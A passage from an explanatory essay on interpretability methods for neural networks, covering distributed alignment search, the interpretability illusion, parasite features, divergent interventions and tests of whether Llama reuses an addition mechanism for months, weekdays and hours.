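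The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, though. A rotation may miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly, but if we allow non-linear maps in order to find it, we may get a perfect score on a network that doesn't have the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher score. The competition entry that added non-linear functions to DAS is an example of this dilemma.

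Linearity has decent arguments behind it. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the current activations, so information stored along a direction is available to it immediately. Geiger and colleagues also write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though most of the research they cite looked only for linear representations, which weakens this evidence.

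Small recurrent networks provide a counterexample. Csordás and others, whose work Geiger and colleagues describe, trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the activation along that direction. When the same symbol appeared at two positions, both were stored along the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Some apparent exceptions are harmless, however. Language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle, which takes two coordinates, but a rotation can still isolate those two from the rest.

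Ideally we would know when training produces linear representations. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies this with two concepts, shape and colour. It measures α, the cosine of the angle between the direction from "red circle" to "red square" and the direction from "blue circle" to "blue square". If shape has the same direction whatever the colour, α is 1. The analogous question for addition is whether the direction from "no carry" to "carry" is the same for small sums as for large ones.

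For a simple linear network, they derive the value of α at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Here ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y describes the training targets. Each is the strength of the part that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone. If either is zero, α is 1 and the representation is perfectly linear in this sense. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6, so the two directions are about 53° apart.

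The exact formula depends on strong assumptions about the network and the data, but the qualitative result seems useful. Linearity comes in degrees and depends on the data. In a convolutional network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, α levelled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that common activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, make concept directions less parallel. Removing these steps helped linear probes generalise in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Experimenters who use rotations may therefore get better results by intervening just before a non-linear step than just after it.

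So linear maps are a reasonable default, but a low score with a rotation is weak evidence that a variable is absent. A high score isn't conclusive either. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task. Rotations can also connect directions that the network keeps separate, as the next section explains.

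### Several explanations with simple maps

Even if everyone agreed to use simple maps, several explanations could still pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is True when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The question is which of these the network uses, and where.

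They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then searched each circuit for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. For example, a neuron whose activation is A + B takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes "A or B" if we count values above 0.5 as True, and "A and B" if we count only values above 1.5 as True. The neighbouring neurons rule out some of these interpretations, but an average of 535.8 per circuit still worked.

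They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 placements with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, so these figures don't mean there are tens of thousands of deeply different theories. If a network has two neurons that do the same job, both placements may be correct. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added. That leaves just 16 combinations of a base and a source, which is very little data for ruling out explanations. The more important finding is that two different algorithms both got perfect scores in the same network.

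Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. These counts leave out networks where the search found nothing.

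By contrast, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. The number fell as the gates increased from one to four, with no clear change after that. This may be because a network that computes more gates has fewer spare neurons that could fit another explanation. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem may be less severe in them than their size would suggest, but nobody can search them exhaustively to check.

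The largest network they tried distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked.

Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because no single explanation was the simplest. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria instead. An explanation should account for all of the network's states, and anyone who leaves out a component should show that it has no effect.

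### Measuring the power of the map

Researchers can't avoid choosing an alignment map, but they can check how much of the score is due to it.

The simplest check is to repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same kind of map, the same training data and the same site. If the untrained copy scores just as well, the result is not evidence of what the network learned. But the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much the network learned. The smaller Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, and they can't have learned a negative amount. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had squeezed the models' activations into a narrow range of directions, which made the information harder for the map to reach.

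Another check is to search for a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as the one that tests for primes. It should solve the task but make different predictions from the serious candidate on a known share of the swaps. If the map can make both algorithms pass the test, it is too powerful. The wrong algorithm should also be about as easy for the map to pass wrongly as the serious one. The *x*₁ algorithm is a poor choice because it needs the map to transfer an object made of four numbers, whereas "left pair equal" is a single yes or no. A map could be too weak to make the first pass wrongly but strong enough to do so for the second. Researchers who study probes have long taken a similar precaution by measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

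As in tests from outside, researchers should hold out whole kinds of input, such as new names. The test is also worth running on the untrained network, because a map that has learned the rule itself could pass there too.

Finally, researchers should report scores for a range of maps, from the identity map to a deep reversible network, instead of only the best map's score. Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity, but researchers can still compare a trained network with an untrained one at each level of complexity. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and untrained networks scored similarly with an eight-layer map but differently with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they admit they can't give a formal reason why it should.

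## When the intervention creates the effect it reports

A rotation is too simple to perform addition, but it can make a network appear to have a variable that it lacks. This happens when a swap reads the difference between two inputs along one direction and writes it along another, although the network never connects the two directions.

### Making a subject's gender control its verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that English doesn't have. Suppose masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects took plural ones, so that "The man next to the counter" continued with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A model that has learned English doesn't follow this rule, so we wouldn't expect to find a variable for it inside the model.

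Suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates, *g* and *s*. The coordinate *g* is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and *s* is −1 for a singular subject. Later layers choose the verb from *s* alone, and the verb is plural if *s* exceeds 0. Every subject in the test is singular, so the model always chooses a singular verb.

We can redescribe this state with the coordinates *a* = *g* + *s* and *b* = *g*. Since *s* = *a* − *b*, no information is lost, and this is a valid linear alignment map. The base sentence is about a man, so its state is (−1, −1), with *a* = −2 and *b* = −1. The source sentence is about a woman, so its state is (+1, −1), with *a* = 0. Copying *a* from the source and keeping the base's *b* gives *s* = 0 − (−1) = +1. The source differs from the base by 2 in gender, but the swap changes number by 2 instead. The state moves from (−1, −1) to (−1,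 +1), and the model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are".

A rotation can't quite do this here, because it must read and write along the same direction. Even at the best angle, 45 degrees, only half of the difference reaches *s*. The state moves from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), and the verb stays singular because *s* doesn't exceed 0. But if the two genders were twice as far apart, at −2 and +2, the same rotation would raise *s* to +1 and the verb would become plural. So whether a rotation can make this false connection depends on the distances between activations.

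The map's score also depends on the choice of test pairs. Copying *a* from a masculine sentence into a feminine one lowers *s* to −3, so the verb is singular, as the invented rule predicts. Swapping *a* between two sentences of the same gender changes nothing. This fits the rule for masculine sentences, but the rule predicts a plural verb for feminine ones. The map scores 100% if every pair has one masculine and one feminine sentence, and 75% if the four gender combinations are equally common.

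Like pairs reveal this failure only if the experimenter checks them against the rule. Sutter and colleagues included like pairs when they trained maps for this task, but the target for those pairs was to keep the odds of a plural verb the same, which the toy map would do.

### The original illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an earlier version of this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call a direction causally disconnected if no change along it can affect the output, and dormant if it has about the same value on all normal inputs but moving it could change the output. In a swap along a mixture of the two, a difference in the disconnected direction activates the dormant one.

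Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected and the second is dormant, so the third alone determines the output. Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 7. Swapping the third unit changes the output to 7, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first and second units changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), which also gives the correct output, 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, although neither unit affects the output when the network runs normally.

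They then looked for the illusion in GPT-2, on the task of completing sentences about two people, such as Anna and Tom. The variable was which name came first. They trained DAS to find a single direction for this variable in an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. For comparison, they also trained DAS on the token's main list of activations, which every layer updates.

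They measured how much of the correct name's lead over the wrong name each swap removed. At 100%, the lead is gone on average.

| What the swap replaces | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the main list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
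| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, but replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of that answer's lead. The layer's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the main list kept nearly all of its effect in the same test, and further experiments supported the idea that GPT-2 uses it.

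The MLP direction rarely changed the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues still consider its 46.7% effect large, because several components usually contribute to one answer and three effects of that size would reverse it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* interprets the illusion by comparing it with a swap of the network's whole state at a site. That swap leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the network doesn't produce the trained direction's effect itself. The comparison is useful, but an effect larger than the whole swap's doesn't prove an illusion. The trusted direction inside the main list also had a larger effect than replacing the whole list, removing 140.7% of the lead compared with 123.6%.

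Hase and colleagues found that the best layer for editing a fact isn't always the one where patching locates it. The illusion may also explain this mismatch. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, so such an edit could activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Wu and colleagues' reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, argue that this definition of an illusion is too broad. It can include even intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it may reject good ones. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues found illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated the subspaces.

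Part of the dispute is about directions that later layers ignore. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, an earlier layer may represent a variable faithfully along a direction even if that direction lies partly in a subspace that later layers ignore.

The three-unit network gives this objection some support. We can describe its hidden state along three other perpendicular directions. Of these, the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal, another is disconnected, and the third is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say the labels in the toy network are artificial. They add that redescribing a real transformer this way would require mixing the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the main list.

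The MLP layer might instead contain two genuine representations of the variable, with effects that normally cancel. A swap along only one of them would then stop the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

Wu and colleagues seem right that an overlap with ignored directions is weak evidence by itself. For the MLP layer in GPT-2, however, the evidence also included earlier research on the task and the result of swapping the whole layer. The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

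### When abnormal activations matter

A dormant direction has an effect only when an intervention moves it to a value that normal inputs don't produce. Satchel Grant and colleagues study departures from normal activations more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call an intervened state divergent if it lies outside the range of normal activations for the class it is supposed to represent.

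Even a simple swap can produce a divergent state. Suppose the normal activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates eventually produces points outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also measured divergence in published experiments with three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and found that the resulting activations differed from normal ones more than two samples of normal activations differed from each other.

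This is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations *h* by a weight matrix *W*, and *v* is a change for which *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and the change doesn't affect any later computation. A swap can also be harmless when a variable affects the output only through its sign. The swap may give the variable a size that never occurs with the other activations, but the output stays the same as long as the sign does.

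The harmful kind, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. Their example is a small network that outputs "class A" if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units computes *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ and is active only if the result is positive. Normal inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). None of these gives a positive result, so the unit is always inactive on normal inputs.

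The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference as a steering vector to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The normally silent unit is now at 0.5 and the other two are silent, so the network gives the intended answer, "class A", through a unit that no real class A input uses. Adding the same vector to the other class B state also gives "class A", but through a unit that class A inputs do use, so the output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

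A hidden pathway can also have an effect only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that the silent unit also favours a third class, C. The steered network still outputs A when a context value is below 0.75, but it outputs C between 0.75 and 1, even though the context alone wouldn't produce C in that range. Tests in one context therefore can't rule out such changes in another.

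Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. Someone who only wants to make the network output "class A" may not care which unit is responsible, provided the intervention has passed tests in the contexts where they will use it. But the hidden pathway makes the evidence misleading for someone who claims to have found how the network recognises class A.

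Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped state towards the average of normal states with the same values of the causal variables. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, maps trained with only the penalty worked better on a held-out group of classes than maps trained only on the outputs. But the penalty discourages all divergence, harmless or not, and they warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

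### Parasite features

In the gender example, the false connection can arise without a disconnected or dormant direction. The model may use gender elsewhere, to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses *s* whenever it chooses a verb. The swap ended at (−1, +1), the state we would expect for an ordinary sentence about men.

Sutter and colleagues therefore describe a broader class of false variables, which includes Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some feature from those that don't. Moving activations along a steering direction changes the output predictably. A parasite feature arises when an alignment map uses one of these directions to control the other, although the two are causally independent in the network.

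They prove that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection under three conditions:

1. **Steerability.** There is a steering direction with a threshold *t*. The output is always of one kind when the activations lie above +*t* along this direction, and always of the other kind when they lie below −*t*.
2. **Discrimination.** There is a discriminative direction along which all inputs with the feature lie above +*d* and all inputs without it lie below −*d*.
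3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions aren't parallel, and (*M* + *t*) / 2*d* < *G* / *w*. Here *M* is the farthest that any normal state lies from zero along the steering direction, and *G* is the smallest distance between a normal state and a threshold. The width *w* is the most that two inputs of the same class differ along the discriminative direction.

The inequality ensures that a suitable multiplier exists. The map takes the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction, multiplies it, and adds the result along the steering direction. Two inputs of different classes differ by more than 2*d*, and the multiplied difference must carry any state past the opposite threshold, a distance of up to *M* + *t*. Two inputs of the same class differ by at most *w*, and the multiplied difference must be less than *G* so that the output stays the same.

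For example, if *d* = 1, *w* = 0.2, *M* = 1, *t* = 0.2 and *G* = 0.8, the factor can be any number greater than 0.6 and less than 4. The conditions don't depend on whether the network connects the two directions, and they can hold even if the directions are perpendicular.

In the proof, a swap between inputs of the same class counts as correct if the output doesn't change. That matches the algorithm only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers. It does for addition, but not for the invented grammar rule, where the network gives the wrong verb for a feminine sentence even before the swap.

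Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations. A rotation can't multiply the difference, so the classes must be further apart, with *d* greater than *M* + *t*, and the limit on variation within each class is stricter. The gender example fails this requirement with values of −1 and +1 but meets it with −2 and +2.

They tested the invented rule on real language models with two kinds of map: the rotation used in ordinary DAS, and a rotation followed by an adjustable linear step that can stretch and skew just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the more flexible map gave strong control over the verb in many layers, while the rotation gave weaker control. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer, the flexible map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, and the rotation made it about 8 times more likely. In GPT-2 Medium, both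 maps made it about 12 times more likely, so even ordinary DAS can find a variable for a rule that English doesn't have.

Another test asked Llama-3.1-8B for the overall sentiment of sentences like "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The flexible map made the sentence's topic control the answer, with entertainment leading to "positive" and food to "negative". On new words, swapping in the other topic made the answer assigned to that topic about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. The adjectives should have decided the sentiment, and the swap did not change their topic-independent meaning.

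### Looking for a parasite behind the carry

No researcher would believe that a subject's gender controls its verb, so that parasite feature does no harm. The carry is different because people do expect a network that adds to have one. A researcher who gets a high score for a carry can check it in four ways:

1. Move inputs to points all over the subspace and map the output at each point. If the variable is real, inputs should lie in the region that produces their own answers.
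2. Remove the subspace and see whether the network still does the task, compared with removing random subspaces of the same size.
3. Train the same kind of map to find a nonsensical feature at the same layer.
4. Compare the swapped activations with normal ones, both at the site of the swap and in later layers.

Sutter and colleagues applied the first three to Llama-3.1-8B, in which ordinary DAS had failed to find a carry. With the extra linear step on two coordinates, the swaps at layer 20 gave the predicted answer at least 96.6% of the time. That score alone would suggest that they had found a slightly more complicated representation.

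The map of outputs suggests otherwise. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal of the two-dimensional subspace, and both groups lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by ten lay along the other diagonal. The researchers made the same map for subject-verb agreement, which the network does compute. In that map, sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs.

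They then removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations and let the network finish its sums.

| What they removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The subspace found by the map | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces, average of ten | 99.12% |

Nearly half of all two-digit sums need a carry, so if this subspace held the network's only record of the carry, removing it should have caused many more errors. The subspace can control the tens digit, but the network can add almost as well without it. The network may still use it a little, because removing it lowered the score slightly more than removing random subspaces did, and the scores for the random subspaces varied by only about 0.13 points.

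Sutter and colleagues caution that a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't use the subspace, because language models can compensate for a missing component. They also point out that finding a parasite feature doesn't show that the real one is absent, since the network might represent a carry non-linearly.

For the nonsensical feature, they kept the carry as the input side but supposed that it changes the answer by a number *n* from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The map succeeded for every *n*, with at least 96.6% of swaps giving the predicted answer. No sensible method of addition makes a carry change the result by 3, for example. The high score for 10 is therefore no evidence of a real carry, though the version with 10 could still be true.

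The conclusion about the carry is still less certain than the one about gender and verbs. Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently in a network. One sufficient condition they offer is that the two concepts are unrelated in the training data. Gender and verb number meet this condition, but a carry and a change of ten are closely related in any collection of correct sums. The conclusion about the carry therefore depends on the map of outputs, the removal test and the nonsensical features together.

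### Comparing the swap with normal activations

One possible way to detect false successes is to measure how far a swap moves the activations from their normal range. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to abnormal activations. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could see which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them, so they knew the correct verdict for each intervention.

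The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" and to choose a singular or plural verb. Liu and Chen took the interventions that produced the intended answer and tested whether each detector gave higher scores to those that worked only because of a planted pathway. They report the probability that a detector ranks one of these false successes above a genuine success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two common measures of distance at the site of the swap scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. The false successes were usually closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. A researcher who discarded the most abnormal swaps would discard genuine successes and keep false ones.

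Their own test instead repeats the intervention while holding each neuron in later layers within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer. If much of the support for the answer disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity. All the pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range scored 0.82 or more on this test.

Liu and Chen also planted pathways spread over 128 neurons. Each neuron stayed within its normal range, and only the combination was abnormal. The test did much worse on these pathways in the three larger models, scoring 0.39 to 0.70. A version that first moves the later activations towards similar normal ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those cases, but stayed near chance for pronouns in the Qwen model. They regard this kind of pathway as an unsolved problem.

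When the planted pathways were easy to use, DAS tended to find them. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly from planted pathways that push individual neurons out of range. For verbs, that share was at most about 7% in GPT-2, which has a strong signal of its own, but 17% to 76% in the larger models. A penalty on abnormal activity in later layers cut the share for pronouns in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of examples. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

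These figures show how DAS behaves when someone has planted an easy pathway. Interpretability researchers also need to know how often such pathways exist without anyone planting them. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The researchers then barred DAS from the direction it had found before and from the main direction in which the activations varied. In the Qwen model, 49 of its 154 remaining successes on verbs showed signs of a false pathway. The same restriction produced no such cases in Pythia-6.9B, although DAS succeeded there much more often.

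This is reassuring about ordinary swaps, but only for pathways that push neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to their planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that pushed neurons out of range and at most 2.6% of those that only combined normal values in an abnormal way. The criterion would probably also miss many parasite features. A swap that turns the state for "man" into the state for "men" leaves the later layers doing what they normally do for a plural subject, so there may be nothing abnormal to detect.

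## Testing whether one mechanism serves many cases

A variable can pass every test in one task even if the network uses different variables for the same computation in other tasks. Suppose an experimenter finds a direction that holds the carry in sums written in digits, and the controls for false connections reveal no problem. The network might still use a second direction for sums written in words and a third for adding hours to a time of day, and each would pass the tests in its own task. To find out whether the network has one mechanism or several, the experimenter has to test a result from one task in another.

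### Freezing the map and changing the task

The simplest transfer test is to train the alignment map on some cases, freeze it, and run the same swaps on others. The experimenter might train the map on two-digit sums written in digits, then test it on "twenty-seven plus sixty-four" and on a word problem about apples. A frozen map can't adapt to each format. It also helps to train a fresh map on each format for comparison. If the fresh map scores 95% on word problems and the frozen one scores 40%, the network probably stores the variable somewhere else for word problems. If both score badly, the test is inconclusive.

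Training separate maps is not a substitute for freezing one. Two maps can both score highly at the same layer while using different directions.

The experimenter can also swap values between tasks, for example by copying the carry from a word problem into a sum in digits. This works only if the later steps of one task can use what the earlier steps of the other produced. But near the end of the network, a swap may only copy a finished answer. The experimenter should therefore choose pairs of problems for which copying a shared variable and copying an answer would lead to different outputs.

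Finally, the experimenter can remove the mechanism and see which cases fail. Cases that share the mechanism should fail together, but so will cases that only depend on something more general, such as the ability to read numbers. The test therefore needs an unrelated task that the model should still be able to do after the removal, as well as the usual comparison with random removals.

| Account | Frozen map on new cases | Value swapped between tasks | Removing the located part |
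|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | Works wherever the network can do the task | The receiving task uses the value | All the cases fail, unrelated tasks survive |
| Patchwork | Works for some groups of cases | Works only between cases that use the same piece | Only the cases that use that piece fail |
| Effect created by the intervention | May work wherever both directions exist | May work | Little or nothing fails |
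| Regularity absorbed from data | Works where similar examples were common | Works where similar examples were common | Depends on how many parts store it |

Transfer across cases is good evidence against a patchwork of separate mechanisms but weak evidence against an artefact, because a false connection may also transfer very well. Removing the mechanism is the better test for an artefact, unless backup components compensate for the loss.

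### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran most of these tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it what month comes six months after August, and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the offset was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

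Language models place the months around a circle in their activations, so a model finding the month six months after August might move six steps around that circle. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the same answers, but the second represents the sums 9 and 21 differently before converting both to September.

The researchers first used DAS to find where the model combines its inputs, training a separate map for each task. They located this step in the MLP in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Just before it, swapping the starting month or the offset gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and swaps of the answer began to work. The pattern was much the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The model therefore combines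 its inputs in the same place for all these tasks, which suggests a shared mechanism, but it could be using different neurons in that layer for different tasks.

Swaps between tasks are more informative. If the tasks share a mechanism, copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer February. Swaps from addition gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, compared with at most 14% for guessing. For months, the swaps worked about as often as the model normally gets such questions right.

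They then made the swap in the other direction, from questions about months into sums. In over 60% of cases the model gave the expected number, if we count answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month, so the swap wasn't copying a finished answer. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, although the correct answer to both is March. This is hard to explain if the model had been moving around a circle of twelve months.

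The same swap helps explain some of the model's mistakes. The model gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, where the right total is 30. But in 63% of swaps from wrongly answered questions, the receiving sum came out as the right total. So in many of these cases the model had added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month.

These swaps didn't use a fully frozen map. Feucht and colleagues combined the subspace for addition with the subspace for the other task, so both tasks had contributed some training. A later experiment came closer to a frozen map by using Fourier features, which represent a number by its position on several clocks of different sizes. For example, 22 is at 2 on a clock with ten hours and at 0 on a clock with two hours. It takes several of these small clocks together to identify the number.

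The researchers trained probes on addition prompts only, to read the position of *a* + *b* on each clock. For a clock with *T* hours, the probes predict

sin(2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*) and cos(2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*).

The probes worked reliably for clocks of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 hours, which suit decimal numbers but not months or weekdays. The researchers then used the same probe directions to change the model's answers to cyclic questions. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they set the clocks to 6, which should make the model answer June instead of July. On average, probability moved to the intended targets in all the tasks.

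Two details weaken this result somewhat. The researchers used each task's own DAS subspace to choose which clocks to change in that task. They also had to scale the features to ten times their usual size, which takes the activations well outside their normal range.

The removal test doesn't have that second problem. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the MLP, write strongly to the subspace for the sum in ordinary addition. By the same criterion, 16 neurons matter for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28. Setting the 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left it at 86%.

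Two of the 28 neurons handle the two-hour clock, which records whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers disabled only those two, the model's probabilities on month questions shifted towards the months next to the correct answer. This supports the idea that addition and month questions share a mechanism, because the error could have been predicted from the neurons' role in addition.

The evidence that these tasks share an addition step is therefore strong, at least in this model. They don't share the whole computation, though, because turning 14 into February requires different knowledge from turning 14:00 plus four hours into 18:00. The researchers didn't analyse how the model does the conversion. They also tested only questions that count forwards, so "four months before July" might work differently.

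The clocks may also explain why Sutter and colleagues found a parasite when they looked for a carry in this model. On a clock with a hundred hours, 27 and 64 are turns of 27% and 64%, which add up to a turn of 91% without carrying from the ones to the tens, so the model may have no carry.

### Does a bag of heuristics conflict with a shared adder?

The "bag of heuristics" account from 2024 seems at first to contradict all this. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* based it on four language models, including an earlier Llama of the same size. In 226 − 68 = 158, for instance, one neuron activates because the result of the subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number, and the model gives the correct answer because their combined effect gives that answer the highest score.

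The researchers took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to rules that a person could state. They then disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and it usually fell less on other prompts.

We would expect this uneven failure from a patchwork of rules. The drop was only partial because several rules support each answer, and because some neurons do not activate on prompts where their rule should apply. On average, more neurons matched the prompts the model got wrong than those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

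Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies addressed different questions. Feucht and colleagues examined whether several tasks use the same neurons, while the earlier study examined whether the neurons for one task carry out a single algorithm. A network could add using a collection of separate rules and reuse the whole collection for months, weekdays and hours. Swaps between tasks would then still succeed, even though the shared mechanism was not a single algorithm.

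The two descriptions may cover some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums of 2, 7, 12 and 17 follows a rule about last digits, and it is also one of the neurons for the five-hour clock. The 2024 method would probably label this neuron as following a rule, because the method required only a 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest prompts and the prompts that a rule picks out.

The two studies do disagree about how organised the pieces are. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes unrelated rules that each add a little support, and treats Fourier features as only part of the explanation. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons for one clock each write an arrow in the same plane, and that these arrows add up to one that points at the correct position. That looks more like an algorithm than a vote among unrelated rules. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one layer and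 one operation, so their analysis doesn't cover most of the neurons in the earlier study.

The sharing also seems to have limits. In the 2024 study, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations mattered for that operation alone. A model could use the same adder for months and numbers but largely separate machinery for multiplication. Swapping results between addition and subtraction, with a frozen map, would be a good way to find out where the sharing stops.

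### Changing one weight at a time

Interventions on weights can test whether many cases share a mechanism without an alignment map. If a weight belongs to a shared mechanism, changing it should affect all of those cases in a related way. For example, a program might draw a face by first ignoring the difference between left and right, so that it treats horizontal positions 3 and −3 alike. Any change to a later step then alters both sides of the face in the same way. A program with separate instructions for each side could draw the same face, but changing one number in those instructions would spoil the symmetry.

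*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with real networks. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows the network's outputs for every possible input. The main example is a roughly symmetric skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which of 15 variants should have offspring. The researchers then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using the standard method, to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

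When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, varying single weights distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning and nearly always broke the symmetry. The individual neurons also differed. The bred network had symmetric patterns from its early layers on, while the trained one seemed to produce no symmetry until its last layer.

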